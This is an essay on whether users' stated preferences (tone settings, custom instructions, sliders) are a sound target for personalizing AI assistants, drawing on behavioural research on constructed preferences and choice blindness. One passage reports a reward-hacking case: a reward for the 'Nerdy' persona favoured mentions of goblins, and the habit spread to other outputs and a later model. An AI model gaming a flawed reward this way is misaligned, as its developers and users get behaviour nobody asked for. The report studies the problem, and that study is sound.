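# Are Users' Declared Preferences a Sound Target for Personalized AI?

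## What does it mean to aim an AI at what users say they want?

Personalization means adjusting a general-purpose AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, to the person who uses it. A developer can infer what suits someone from their past conversations, or can ask them. A *declared preference* is what the user says in reply, whether by picking a setting, moving a slider, answering a survey or typing an instruction. Economists and psychologists more often call this a "stated preference", and they were debating how far to trust it decades before chatbots existed. A *steerable model* is one whose behaviour a user's settings or instructions can adjust. Aiming the model at a declared preference means judging its answers by how closely they match what the user said.

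The usual argument for asking users what they want is that people differ. When OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's tone options in November 2025, Fidji Simo's *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* explained that "one default clearly can't meet everyone's needs". That is hard to dispute, but it leaves open whether each person's stated preferences are the right replacement for the default.

A job applicant might set an AI assistant to give answers that are warm and encouraging, and also concise, then use it to prepare for interviews and get comments on cover letters. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* uses a request for interview tips as its sample prompt. With warmth turned up, the sample answer opens with "You've got this" and suggests preparing a few strong stories, practising aloud and showing curiosity about the team. With warmth turned down, it recommends researching the company, practising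 answers to common questions, collecting relevant examples, bringing questions about the role and confirming the logistics. Both answers are 26 words long, but the warm one uses ten of them for encouragement and gives three pieces of advice instead of five. These are a company's illustrations, not measurements, but they show a trade-off between encouragement and advice that the applicant didn't address in either request.

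### The controls

ChatGPT has the fullest set of tone controls among the products described here. Its preset styles are Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI describes Friendly as warm and chatty and Efficient as concise and plain, so the applicant wants the warmth of one and the concision of the other. Four finer controls adjust warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. According to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, they arrived in December 2025, each with the options more, less and default. None of the four sets length. The applicant could pick Efficient and turn warmth up, or pick Friendly and add a written request for short answers, but the two approaches may not produce the same kind of response.

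These controls were still there in late 2026. In October, the consumer columnist Kim Komando counted five settings and wrote that most people have never opened them (*These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, 2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list no change to them between mid-August and the end of October.

Other companies offer different sets of styles. Amazon's Alexa+ voice assistant has four, Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy, each built from five dimensions: expressiveness, emotional openness, formality, directness and humour. Sweet is warm and encouraging, while Brief is short and direct, and users have to choose one style per device. The same person can therefore have Sweet in the kitchen and Brief in the study. Anthropic's *Tailor Claude's responses to your personal style* lists Formal, Concise and Explanatory as Claude's presets. Users can also create a custom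 style by describing it or uploading a sample of their writing. A sample is an unusual kind of declared preference, because the software has to infer from it what the user wants.

Some products let users write their preferences in their own words instead of choosing from a menu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives a limit of 1,500 characters on the cheapest plans and 5,000 on most others, and the instructions apply to all chats at once. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features*, as of May 2026, describes one set of instructions for the whole account and others for particular projects. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Always give me vegetarian recipes." Google's office software keeps a separate set of instructions, and *Customize Gemini in Workspace's responses with your instructions* suggests requesting a professional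 but enthusiastic tone. Microsoft 365 Copilot has a similar box.

Some products ask users about their preferences directly. ChatGPT's shopping feature, which OpenAI launched in November 2025, asks clarifying questions before it recommends anything. *Profile settings*, an older help page from the AI search service Perplexity, invites users to enter their interests, values, language and dietary needs. El Plural's *Cómo cambiar la personalidad de tu IA* (June 2026), a Spanish news guide, counted eight major assistants whose answers users can adapt in some way.

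Users' choice of settings shows what they want only to the extent that they understand what the settings do. Someone who cannot picture the result of a setting is expressing a preference about its label. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) reports a study in which people adjusted a chatbot's personality with sliders, one at a time. Most were satisfied with the design, but one participant found it hard to imagine the combined effect of all the sliders. Another could not always perceive a change of a notch or two, though a third clearly noticed shifts in cadence and tone. Seven asked for preset personalities as starting points.

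Settings also have limits. OpenAI notes that a saved memory can override a preset, instructions in the conversation can adjust it, and it may not apply to text a user asks ChatGPT to write. The applicant's warmth setting therefore applies to comments on a cover letter, but the letter itself should sound like a cover letter.

### From a setting to the model's behaviour

The simplest way for a developer to act on a declared preference is to add a sentence or paragraph about it to the *system prompt*, a block of instructions that comes before the user's first message and that the model processes along with it. Custom instructions seem to work roughly like this, since OpenAI tells programmers who want a similar effect to use a system message. OpenAI also uses information from custom instructions to improve its models, partly to teach them to adapt "without overdoing it", so unless the user opts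 out, a preference used in the prompt can later become training material too.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a preset that relied on both a system prompt and training. Until March 2026, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt called for "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". OpenAI had also trained the model for the role by reinforcement learning, which makes kinds of output more likely when they earn a high score, called the reward. The reward for nerdiness favoured mentions of goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, answers with those words scored higher than answers to the same problem without them. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

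The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy setting. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training creature words rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting, mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did. People who hadn't chosen a personality got part of a style that OpenAI built for those who chose Nerdy. Even the people who picked Nerdy hadn't asked for goblins. They chose a word from a menu, and OpenAI based the reward on its own interpretation of that word.

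Training can also distinguish between individuals. *Preference fine-tuning* is further training on people's judgements of which answers are better. Usually, the developer trains a reward model to predict the judgements of many people together, then trains the assistant to score well on it. Such a *pooled model* has no information about the particular user. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) describes two ways to add it. The developer can feed facts about the user into a shared reward model or give each user some parameters of their own. The paper's own method keeps a small set of shared reward functions and learns only how much weight each user puts on them. It also trains the starting weights to adapt to a new user from little data, because no single user will supply much.

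An invented example shows how the weights affect the choice of answer. Suppose there are two shared functions, warmth and brevity. A long, kind answer scores 0.9 on warmth and 0.2 on brevity, and a short, neutral one scores 0.3 and 0.9. With equal weights, the short answer wins by 0.60 to 0.55. With weights of 0.7 for warmth and 0.3 for brevity, the long answer wins by 0.69 to 0.48. The declared preference, "warm and concise", is compatible with both sets of weights. A system of this kind would normally infer the weights from the applicant's choices between answers, so it would no longer be aiming at the declaration alone.

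A third technique changes the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at each layer while producing text, and leaves the prompt and the model's parameters as they are. A *steering vector* is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a trait. To find one, researchers typically run the model under contrasting instructions and take the average difference in activations. *Steering at the Source* (2026), for instance, pairs prompts that call for jokes and puns with prompts that forbid them. Adding the vector v at strength α changes the activations from h to h + αv, and a slider can control α. In *PERSONA* (2026), the strength runs from −2 to +2 for each of the "Big Five" personality traits. The software predicts a suitable value at every turn of the conversation and by default drops any adjustment smaller than 0.5.

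The applicant's request would need at least two vectors, and *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that vectors simply added together often interfere, because the shift from one distorts the effect of the next. The paper proposes applying them in sequence to reduce the problem. Without a fix like this, the AI could behave wrongly even when the user has stated a preference clearly, and the user's later complaint would be evidence about the engineering, not the preference.

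*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends using prompts for the immediate context and training for "stable long-term preferences". It argues that prompts can guide surface behaviour but do not easily change how a model reasons. This advice assumes that users have stable preferences to store, but many psychologists think that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it.

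### What the applicant wants

So far the applicant has asked for warmth and brevity. These two requests are the declared preference, and they are all that a settings page records.

Now suppose that on the first evening the app shows two versions of its interview advice and asks which is better. The applicant picks the longer one, with worked examples, and the next day types "tell me more" after almost every short answer. Someone who saw only the log would conclude that the applicant likes detail. Economists call what a person's choices imply a *revealed preference*, and for an AI assistant the term also covers ratings of particular answers and patterns of use. Companies act on such evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI relied on existing users' choices in place of a declaration by new users. It stopped making ChatGPT ask each time, by default, before using data from newly connected health accounts,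 and explained in its release notes that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen that setting.

After three weeks and two interviews, the applicant can judge the assistant from experience that neither the settings nor the early clicks could reflect. This judgment is called *evaluation after use*. The applicant may have grown tired of the encouragement, or it may have become the only reason they open the app.

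Then a friend reads the cover letter and points out a weak opening paragraph, which the assistant had passed over in its kind comments. The applicant wonders whether the warmth was a mistake, since the aim was to get a job, or was worthwhile despite the missed flaw, because without it they would have stopped applying in the first week. *Reflective endorsement* is approval that a person gives, or would give, after considering the relevant facts, the consequences and their own reasons. It is harder to observe than the others because it includes approval that a person would give only if they reconsidered, and most people never reconsider a tone setting.

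Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) announced a dashboard that summarizes up to a year of a person's use, asks what they would rather keep doing themselves, and lets them decide whether the time they spend fits their goals. Users can also set quiet hours, which produce reminders they can dismiss. Anthropic calls these reminders expressions of the user's own preferences. If someone sets quiet hours on Sunday and dismisses the reminder on Tuesday night, the preference they declared conflicts with the one their behavior revealed, though both are their own.

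The example does not support a fixed ranking of these from crude to authentic, with the setting at the bottom and reflection at the top. If the applicant picks long answers late at night out of nerves and regrets it in the morning, the original request for brevity is closer to what they endorse than anything in the log.

### What would make the target sound

A declared preference is a sound target to the extent that it does well on four questions:

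1. Does the declaration stay the same under equivalent questions?
2. Does it predict the user's later choices and ratings?
3. Does the user still approve of it after use and reflection?
4. Does it have authority because the user made it, whatever it predicts?

An *elicitation method* is a way of asking people what they prefer, by having them choose, rate, rank or price options, or describe what they want in words. *Procedure invariance* is the requirement that equivalent methods give the same order of preference. If the applicant rates warm answers above neutral ones, they should not reverse that order when choosing directly between the same answers. Alexa's menu makes people choose between Sweet and Brief, while ChatGPT lets them ask for some of each. These methods are not equivalent, so someone who ends up with different results on the two has not been inconsistent.

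Knowing a user's declared preferences helps predict their later ratings only if it improves on a pooled model, which makes the same guess about everyone. If nearly everybody likes warm answers, a user's warmth setting will agree with their later ratings but give the developer no new information. The improvement could also vary by trait. For example, a request for fewer emojis might be informative while a request for brevity is not.

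Users' approval after use can also differ from their approval on reflection, as when someone enjoys a flattering assistant for months and then rejects the habit. A declared preference passes fully only if the user approves of the result both times. The timing of these judgments matters because the assistant may itself have changed the user by then.

Whether a stated preference has authority is a separate question that experiments alone can't settle. A customer who asks a barber to take off an inch is owed an inch, even if the barber has excellent grounds for predicting that they would be happier with two. The applicant's request for short answers may place a similar obligation on the assistant. Hardly anyone thinks this obligation is unlimited, and developers write their own rules about when to depart from a setting. But if the obligation has any force, showing that the applicant usually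 clicks on the longer answer is not by itself a reason to send it.

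## Do users have settled preferences before a menu asks?

A settings menu is easiest to defend if users already know what they want and only need somewhere to record it. Standard economic theory goes further and assumes that each person has a complete and consistent ranking of all the options and picks the highest-ranked one available. On this view, a badly designed questionnaire can measure users' preferences inaccurately, but those preferences exist before users answer it.

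In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often form a preference only when asked for it. Psychologists call the result a *constructed preference*. Slovic borrowed a joke about three baseball umpires, in which the first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thought the third umpire best described preferences about options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments.

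The psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, on whose work Slovic drew, described an "adaptive decision maker" who has several ways of deciding and uses whichever suits the task. Such a person might start from a number already in view and adjust it, ignore whatever the options have in common, or choose by the most important attribute. The method can change when time is short or when the person has to name a price instead of choosing, and the preference may change with it.

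One way to distinguish the two views is to test for procedure invariance, which means giving the same ranking in answer to any equivalent question. People with a stored ranking should do this, apart from slips, but people who work out their answer afresh each time may not.

### Two bets, two answers

The classic test uses pairs of bets. Here is one pair, in dollars:

- Safe bet: 35 chances in 36 to win $4, and 1 in 36 to lose $1.
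- Long shot: 11 chances in 36 to win $16, and 25 in 36 to lose $1.50.

Their expected values, the average result over many plays, are almost the same:

- Safe bet: (35/36 × $4) − (1/36 × $1) ≈ $3.86
- Long shot: (11/36 × $16) − (25/36 × $1.50) ≈ $3.85

A cautious person may reasonably prefer the safe bet, and someone else the long shot. But whoever prefers the safe bet ought to ask more money for it, because a person's selling price is the sum they would find exactly as good as playing the bet.

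Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found that people often choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. In their first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between a safe bet and a long shot in each of several pairs of imaginary bets. After about an hour of other work, they set the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the safe bet about half the time, and in about five out of six of those cases they later put a higher price on the long shot. Psychologists call this a *preference reversal*. Of the 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. Choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safe bet was rare, and 144 students never did it.

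Carelessness would not produce such a lopsided pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what to expect if the students had one true preference in each pair but sometimes made mistakes when choosing or pricing. Let p be the probability that the true preference is for the safe bet. The proportions observed in the first experiment imply that p(1 − p) is 0.295, which is impossible because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25. The other two experiments also gave impossible values. The students weren't indifferent either, since 65% never rated a preference as "slight", and they felt as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about the rest.

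In the second experiment, people stated the most they would pay to play a bet, which made reversals less common but did not eliminate them. The same people seem to have looked at different parts of the bets when choosing than when pricing. Across 49 pairs, they were more likely to choose the safe bet when the long shot carried the larger possible loss (a correlation of 0.82), but these losses did not affect their prices in the same way. A long shot with a relatively large prize tended to get the higher price (0.55), but the relative size of the prizes was almost unrelated to which bet people chose (−0.03).

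In the third experiment, 14 students played bets on a roulette wheel for real money. The bets included the pair above, with points in place of dollars. The students made every choice and set every price three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. Six still reversed whenever they had chosen a safe bet, and five sometimes did.

The researchers then tried to talk 11 of these students out of it. Six changed their answers after a little persuasion, three only after seeing how the pattern could cost them money, and two never did. Lichtenstein and Slovic also published a transcript of an interview with a student who had chosen the safe bet all three times but priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein described a series of trades in which the student would buy the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet, and sell the safe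 bet back for 401. The student would then own neither bet and be 149 points poorer, and Lichtenstein could repeat the trades. The student laughed and saw the point, but said that cutting the price of the long shot to 399 would only be "to make myself look rational", and would still rather play the safe bet. It is hard to say whether the choice or the price was the mistake, since the student stood by both.

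Economists had good reason to hope that the effect would go away, but it persisted in their own experiments. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to "discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", as Slovic quotes them. They listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, including that people might behave peculiarly when the experimenters are psychologists. They added special incentives, let people say that they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the tasks and for changes in income, tested whether people were bargaining, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals remained. They also remained when later researchers raised the stakes, put the money on the desk in front of the participants, or let them trade bets in a market. Lichtenstein and Slovic had by then found reversals in a Las Vegas casino, where 87% of the people who chose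 the likelier bet in one pair set a higher price on the other.

### Why the answers come apart

In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced the source of the contradictions by adding a cash option between a person's two prices. Suppose someone prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $5.50, then takes $5 in cash over the long shot. They have priced the long shot higher than their choice implies. By this method, about 10% of reversals came from circular preferences. The other 90% came from a mismatch between choosing and pricing, mostly because people overpriced the long shot in this sense. As Slovic points out, this does not mean that the choices were right and the prices wrong.

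Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, explained such mismatches with a model in which the task changes how much each attribute counts. For an option with two attributes, x and y, a simple version is:

V_r(x, y) = α_r f(x) + β_r g(y)

V is the value that the person puts on the option. The functions f and g turn the amount of each attribute into value and stay the same whatever the question. The weights α and β have the subscript r, for response, because they depend on what the person has to do. In a matching task, for instance, the person fills in a missing number so that two options become equally attractive. If x is the more important attribute, the model predicts that it will count for more when people choose than when they match:

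α_choice / β_choice > α_matching / β_matching

One problem the researchers used to test this prediction concerned two road safety programmes. Programme X would save more lives than programme Y, but at a higher cost per life. When people chose directly, 67% took X. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in a value that would make the programmes equally good. The researchers inferred choices from these values. For example, someone who thought X would be as good as Y at a cost below $55 million, its actual cost in the problem, would presumably choose Y at the actual cost. Only 4% of the inferred choices favoured X.

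One person could do both if they valued a life differently in each task. Suppose programme X saves 100 lives for $55 million and programme Y saves 30 for $12 million, so X saves 70 more lives for an extra $43 million. If the person values a life at $800,000 when choosing, the extra lives are worth $56 million and they pick X. If they value a life at $400,000 when matching, the extra lives are worth $28 million, so they write in $40 million as the cost at which X equals Y. That answer implies they would prefer Y when X costs $55 million, which reverses their choice even though the programmes are the same.

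Tversky and his co-authors suggested that people choosing between options tend to use a simple rule, which is to take the option that is better on the most important attribute. This rule is easy to apply and justify. Matching forces people to work out how much of one attribute they would give up for another. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that the most important attribute counts for less in ratings than in choices, but for more than in matching.

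When people choose between the bets, they go mainly by the chance of winning, but when they price them, they pay more attention to the dollar amounts because the price must be in dollars. In a test Slovic describes, reversals fell from 41% with cash prizes to 24% with prizes like a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, so the match between prices and cash prizes accounts for a good part of the effect but not all of it. Reversals also occur without gambles, so difficulty with probabilities is not the whole explanation. When Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

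The weights describe how the answer changes but not the thinking behind it. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan developed query theory in the 2000s to explain that thinking. They began with another puzzle, why people want more money to part with an object than they would pay to get it. According to the theory, people judge what something is worth by asking themselves questions one at a time, such as "why would I want this?" and "why wouldn't I?" The first question brings up the most reasons, partly because those reasons then make others harder to remember. Sellers begin with the reasons for having the object and buyers with the reasons against it, so they arrive at different prices from the same knowledge.

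To test this, researchers had people list their thoughts in order and scored the lists from +1, if every reason for a high value came first, to −1, if every reason for a low value did. Sellers scored 0.62 and buyers 0.26. When the researchers told people to start with the question they would normally have considered second, the gap between sellers' and buyers' prices shrank or disappeared. This is good evidence for the theory because it shows that changing the order of people's thoughts changes their prices.

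If something similar happens on a settings page, the labels may matter a good deal. The job applicant who sees a control marked "warm" probably thinks of its benefits first, then of its drawbacks in less detail. If the control had offered "fewer compliments, more corrections", the same person might have thought first about improving the cover letter. This prediction is drawn from experiments on prices, but nothing in the theory limits it to prices.

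### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

Constructed preferences can be consistent, so a developer can't identify settled preferences just by asking each user twice and trusting those who give the same answer. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) shows why. In some of its six experiments, people first considered a price that came from the digits of their own social security number, then said how much they would pay for various familiar products. This irrelevant number strongly affected their first valuations. Later valuations were sensible in relation to the earlier ones, so that people would pay more for a better product or a larger quantity.

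Suppose two hypothetical shoppers bid on the same two bottles of wine. The shopper with low digits offers $10 for the ordinary bottle and $15 for the good one, while the shopper with high digits offers $30 and $45. Each ranks the bottles correctly and would probably do so again tomorrow. Anyone who met only one of them would think that shopper knew what wine is worth, because the arbitrariness is visible only when the two are compared.

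A user who sets warmth to high and confirms it a month later may have wanted that much warmth all along, or may be sticking to a first answer that could easily have been different. Consistency tests, such as tests of procedure invariance, can show that a declared preference is unstable, but passing them does not show that the preference existed before the first question.

It is less clear how long a constructed preference lasts. MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes preferences as malleable until someone makes a first decision, which then "imprints" them for later ones. By contrast, Simon and colleagues (2008) found that the shifts in preference that occurred as people made a decision had faded after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. These results may be compatible, because people can easily remember and reuse a price they have named,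 but may no longer need the feeling that one option has become more attractive once they have decided.

In either case, the saved setting persists. If the applicant came to like brevity while comparing presets, that preference may pass within hours while the preset stays in force for months. Someone who orders the same lunch every day can reconsider each time, but an AI assistant keeps applying the old answer without asking again.

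### Missing a swapped choice

In the bet and wine examples, people constructed their answers when asked. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, then sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. This is called *choice blindness*.

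Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the trick with answers from an AI. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers and picked the better one in each pair, as workers do when AI companies collect judgements for preference fine-tuning. After some of these choices, a page showed a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs.

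One participant compared two answers about why Lucifer is known as the morning star and picked the one that explained the link with Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised this second answer as specific and accurate.

A diner who eats the wrong soup without complaint may have forgotten the order, not cared, or not wanted to make a fuss. The same explanations are possible here, and each has different implications for declared preferences.

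Participants could easily forget what they had read, because they were reading pair after pair of unfamiliar text and the page didn't show the two answers side by side. Someone could have a firm reason for preferring one answer and still fail to recognize its wording a moment later. If so, the result is about memory for text, and the original choice might be sound. Some of the justifications fit this explanation poorly, however. The person who praised the Lucifer answer failed to recognize it and also approved of a mistake that was in the rejected answer but not in the chosen one.

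Reluctance to object probably explains part of the result too. The participants were paid workers, and the page stated their supposed choices as fact. Wu found that 40% of them showed some form of awareness of the swaps. Nine people who never objected at the time described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Other justifications matched the answer the person had originally selected rather than the one on the screen. The scoring was also strict. The AI models that coded the responses counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said they had not picked that answer. A complaint about its quality didn't count. The 91% therefore measures how many people failed to protest, and the share who noticed nothing wrong must be lower.

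Wu replies that it doesn't matter to a company collecting ratings whether a worker missed a wrong label or noticed it and kept quiet, because the label does the same damage either way. That is fair for training data, where inconsistent ratings are a known problem, but it doesn't settle whether people have preferences. The participants had already chosen when the swap took place, and Wu did not test whether they would make the same choice again. A better test of weak preference would show them the same pair the next day with the positions reversed. Offering a bonus for catching errors on the page would show how often participants kept quiet out of politeness.

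People's later choices after a swap are stronger evidence that their preferences were weak. Johansson and colleagues reported in 2014 that accepting the wrong face influenced people's later choices. A year earlier, some of the same researchers had shifted voting intentions by secretly reversing people's answers to a political survey. Poor memory and politeness don't easily explain why someone's later preferences would move towards an answer they never gave. Still, people resist more when they care. They caught between a third and a half of the swaps in a study of moral attitudes, against 13% for faces and 9% for AI answers. The procedures differed, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that some attitudes are much firmer than others.

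### Practice and lasting tastes

Plott, who had failed to eliminate preference reversals in 1979, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback to find out what they are. On this account, the answers psychologists collect from people facing an unfamiliar task are early attempts to work out those preferences. Someone who has never eaten an oyster may give a different answer each time they are asked whether they like oysters, but a reliable one after eating a dozen.

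Some evidence supports Plott. Slovic reports that two teams of economists eliminated reversals in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But people in those markets may have learned what the bets were worth to them, or only that contradicting themselves lost them money. The student who refused to name a price of 399 would no doubt have named it after losing enough money, but that wouldn't have shown that the price was right. Ariely and colleagues also found that arbitrary valuations did not become less arbitrary as people gained experience with a product, and that market forces did not necessarily correct them. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, by the same team, questions whether people always know if an activity is pleasant, even a familiar one.

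Even if Plott is right about markets, AI settings provide little of the training that the hypothesis requires. Users get plenty of repetition, but their feedback is patchier, because a user who has chosen warm answers doesn't see the neutral ones they would otherwise have had. Excess emojis are obvious at once, but the applicant may never learn that a blunter comment would have improved the cover letter. Users also face no penalty for holding inconsistent views about tone.

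The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson gave a different reply in 2008. He had done much of the research on how context shapes choices, but he argued that the field had come to neglect what he called inherent preferences. These are lasting dispositions to like or dislike things, and people can have them before they encounter the things themselves. For example, someone may be disposed to hate flattery from software before any software has flattered them. When they first use a gushing assistant, their opinion of it is new, but it comes from a disposition they already had and not from the menu.

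This seems right but incomplete, and the experiments don't rule it out. Lichtenstein and Slovic gave the bets in each pair nearly equal expected values because they wanted to observe reversals. Nobody would expect reversals between a safe bet that pays $4 and an equally safe one that pays $40. The experiments therefore show that people construct preferences when options are close in value, but not how often people face such choices in ordinary life. For a developer, the difficulty is that people may not know their own inherent preferences. If the applicant would hate flattery but has never encountered it, their answer to a menu question about warmth today will reflect something else.

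### Which preferences about an AI are likely to be settled

Nobody has run the whole set of these experiments on AI settings, so any judgment about which preferences are settled has to rest on how closely a given setting resembles the cases researchers have studied. Some requests hardly resemble them at all. A vegetarian who asks for recipes without meat (Google's own example of an instruction) had that preference before seeing the text box. The same goes for someone who needs answers in Portuguese or short paragraphs that work with a screen reader. These preferences have little to do with AI, so people should give the same answer even if the question is asked differently.

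Users probably also have fairly settled preferences about simple matters of style that they have met before. Most have seen emojis in messages for years and know whether they find them irritating. The same may be true of exclamation marks, slang or bulleted lists. Users can see these features, react to them at once and avoid them without giving anything up.

The applicant may truly like both warmth and brevity but have no view on how much of one to give up for the other, because the question has never come up. The safety programmes and the bets are most relevant here, since in both cases the order of preference depended on the weight people gave each attribute, and that weight depended on the task. The problem may be worse when one option sounds more admirable. Slovic describes an experiment in which 41% of people chose better air quality over a better computer but put a higher price on the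 computer, presumably because there are nobler reasons for choosing clean air. An assistant that offers "candid" or "encouraging" is asking a similar question, and some users will pick candour because it is easier to defend.

Preferences about an unfamiliar role for the AI are likely to be the least settled. Before these products existed, few people had considered whether an assistant should challenge a user's plans, remember their bad days or refuse to finish their homework. Users will have relevant values, and perhaps inherent preferences in Simonson's sense, but they still have to work out on the spot what those values imply for a piece of software.

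People may know whether they want more or less of something without having a settled amount in mind. The shoppers with arbitrary prices still ranked the better wine above the ordinary one. Similarly, a user who says "shorter than that" about an answer on the screen is probably reporting a real preference, while a user who sets brevity to seven out of ten may have chosen that number mostly because of where the slider started. ChatGPT's "more" and "less" controls have the advantage of not asking for a number. But they are relative to OpenAI's default, so a user who asked for "less" enthusiasm from one model may want "more" from the next.

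## How much does the form of the question change the answer?

A settings page measures users' preferences as well as storing them, and its design can affect the result. Designers choose which option to select in advance, how many others to list, and whether users see sample answers side by side. Psychologists have tested all three decisions, but with organ donation, cameras and dictionaries, so applying their results to a menu of AI personalities is an inference.

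### The menu as a measuring instrument

In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When the default was not to be a donor, 42% ended up as donors, compared with 82% when the default was to be one. In a third group, which had to choose without a default, 79% said yes. Changing the answer took one click, so effort can't explain much of the gap. People may have read the default as a recommendation, or been reluctant to give up what they already had.

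ChatGPT users start on a preset named Default. If people are more likely to keep a preset because they started on it, more users will keep Default than would pick it from a neutral menu. The saved setting also doesn't show whether a user declared a preference by trying all seven presets and going back to Default, or never opened the settings page.

People also tend to avoid extreme options. In *Choice in Context*, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky (1992) asked one group to choose between cameras priced at $169.99 and $239.99, and the group split evenly. When a second group could also choose a $469.99 camera, 57% took the middle one, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive. If everyone had a fixed ranking of the cameras, adding a third could not have raised the middle camera's share, but it rose from half to 57%. Psychologists call this gain for the middle option the *compromise effect*.

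ChatGPT's warmth control offers "less", "default" and "more", so the default is both the starting point and the compromise between two extremes. If OpenAI added "much more", some users who now leave warmth at the default might move up to "more" because it would no longer be an extreme, even though they like the same amount of warmth as before.

Adding an option can also make a similar but better one more popular. This is called the *attraction effect*. Simonson and Tversky offered people $6 or an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. When they added a less attractive pen, only 2% chose it, but the share taking the elegant one rose to 46%. An AI company might accidentally cause the same effect by listing a "Bubbly" personality that was as warm as Friendly but less useful. Hardly anyone would choose Bubbly, but Friendly might gain users from Candid. This prediction is less certain than the others,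 because users can try an AI personality before choosing it. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found that the effect disappeared when people could taste a drink or see a photo of a hotel room instead of relying on numbers.

Answers also depend on whether people see the options together. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Christopher Hsee (1996) described two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries and in perfect condition, the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the intact one. People who saw only one offered $20 for the larger dictionary or $24 for the intact one. Anyone can see that a torn cover is bad, but few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have, so the number means little without another to compare it with.

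OpenAI's sample answers about interview tips differ in a similar way, since the warm one gives three pieces of advice and the cooler one gives five. An applicant who read only the warm answer would notice the encouragement but have no reason to think three tips was a small number. The same person might pick the cooler answer when seeing both side by side but be happier with the warm one in daily use, where answers come one at a time. It isn't obvious which judgement to trust, because the comparison exposes missing advice that could matter in the interview but can also make people care about a difference they wouldn't otherwise notice.

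*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) comes fairly close to testing this with AI output. People assessed a human's and an AI's notes on offensive wording. When they scored the notes sentence by sentence, they agreed with both about equally. When asked which annotator they preferred, 43.9% chose the AI and 23.4% the human, perhaps because the AI's notes were better formatted. But agreeing with a note is different from preferring its author, so the move from single to joint evaluation may not be the cause.

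### Scores and comparisons

AI companies face the same decision when they collect judgements for preference fine-tuning. They can ask people to score each answer separately or to pick the better of two. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tried both with answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. If answer A scored 5 out of 7 and answer B scored 4, they counted that as a preference for A. The scores and the direct comparisons disagreed in about 60% of 500 cases.

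Most of that disagreement is mild. In 45% of cases, one method gave a tie and the other a preference, which is unsurprising because two decent answers can easily get the same score out of seven. The two methods gave opposite preferences in 14% of cases. People also disagree with each other when the method stays the same. One annotator's comparisons matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. By that scoring, the two methods matched about 63% of the time, so changing the method made roughly as much difference as changing the annotator.

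Whether people scored answers or compared them affected which AI looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. When people judged by comparison, the comparison-trained model raised Alpaca's win rate against a rival by 11.2 percentage points, and the score-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people judged by scores, the gains were about 4 and 5 points respectively, so training on comparisons no longer had an advantage.

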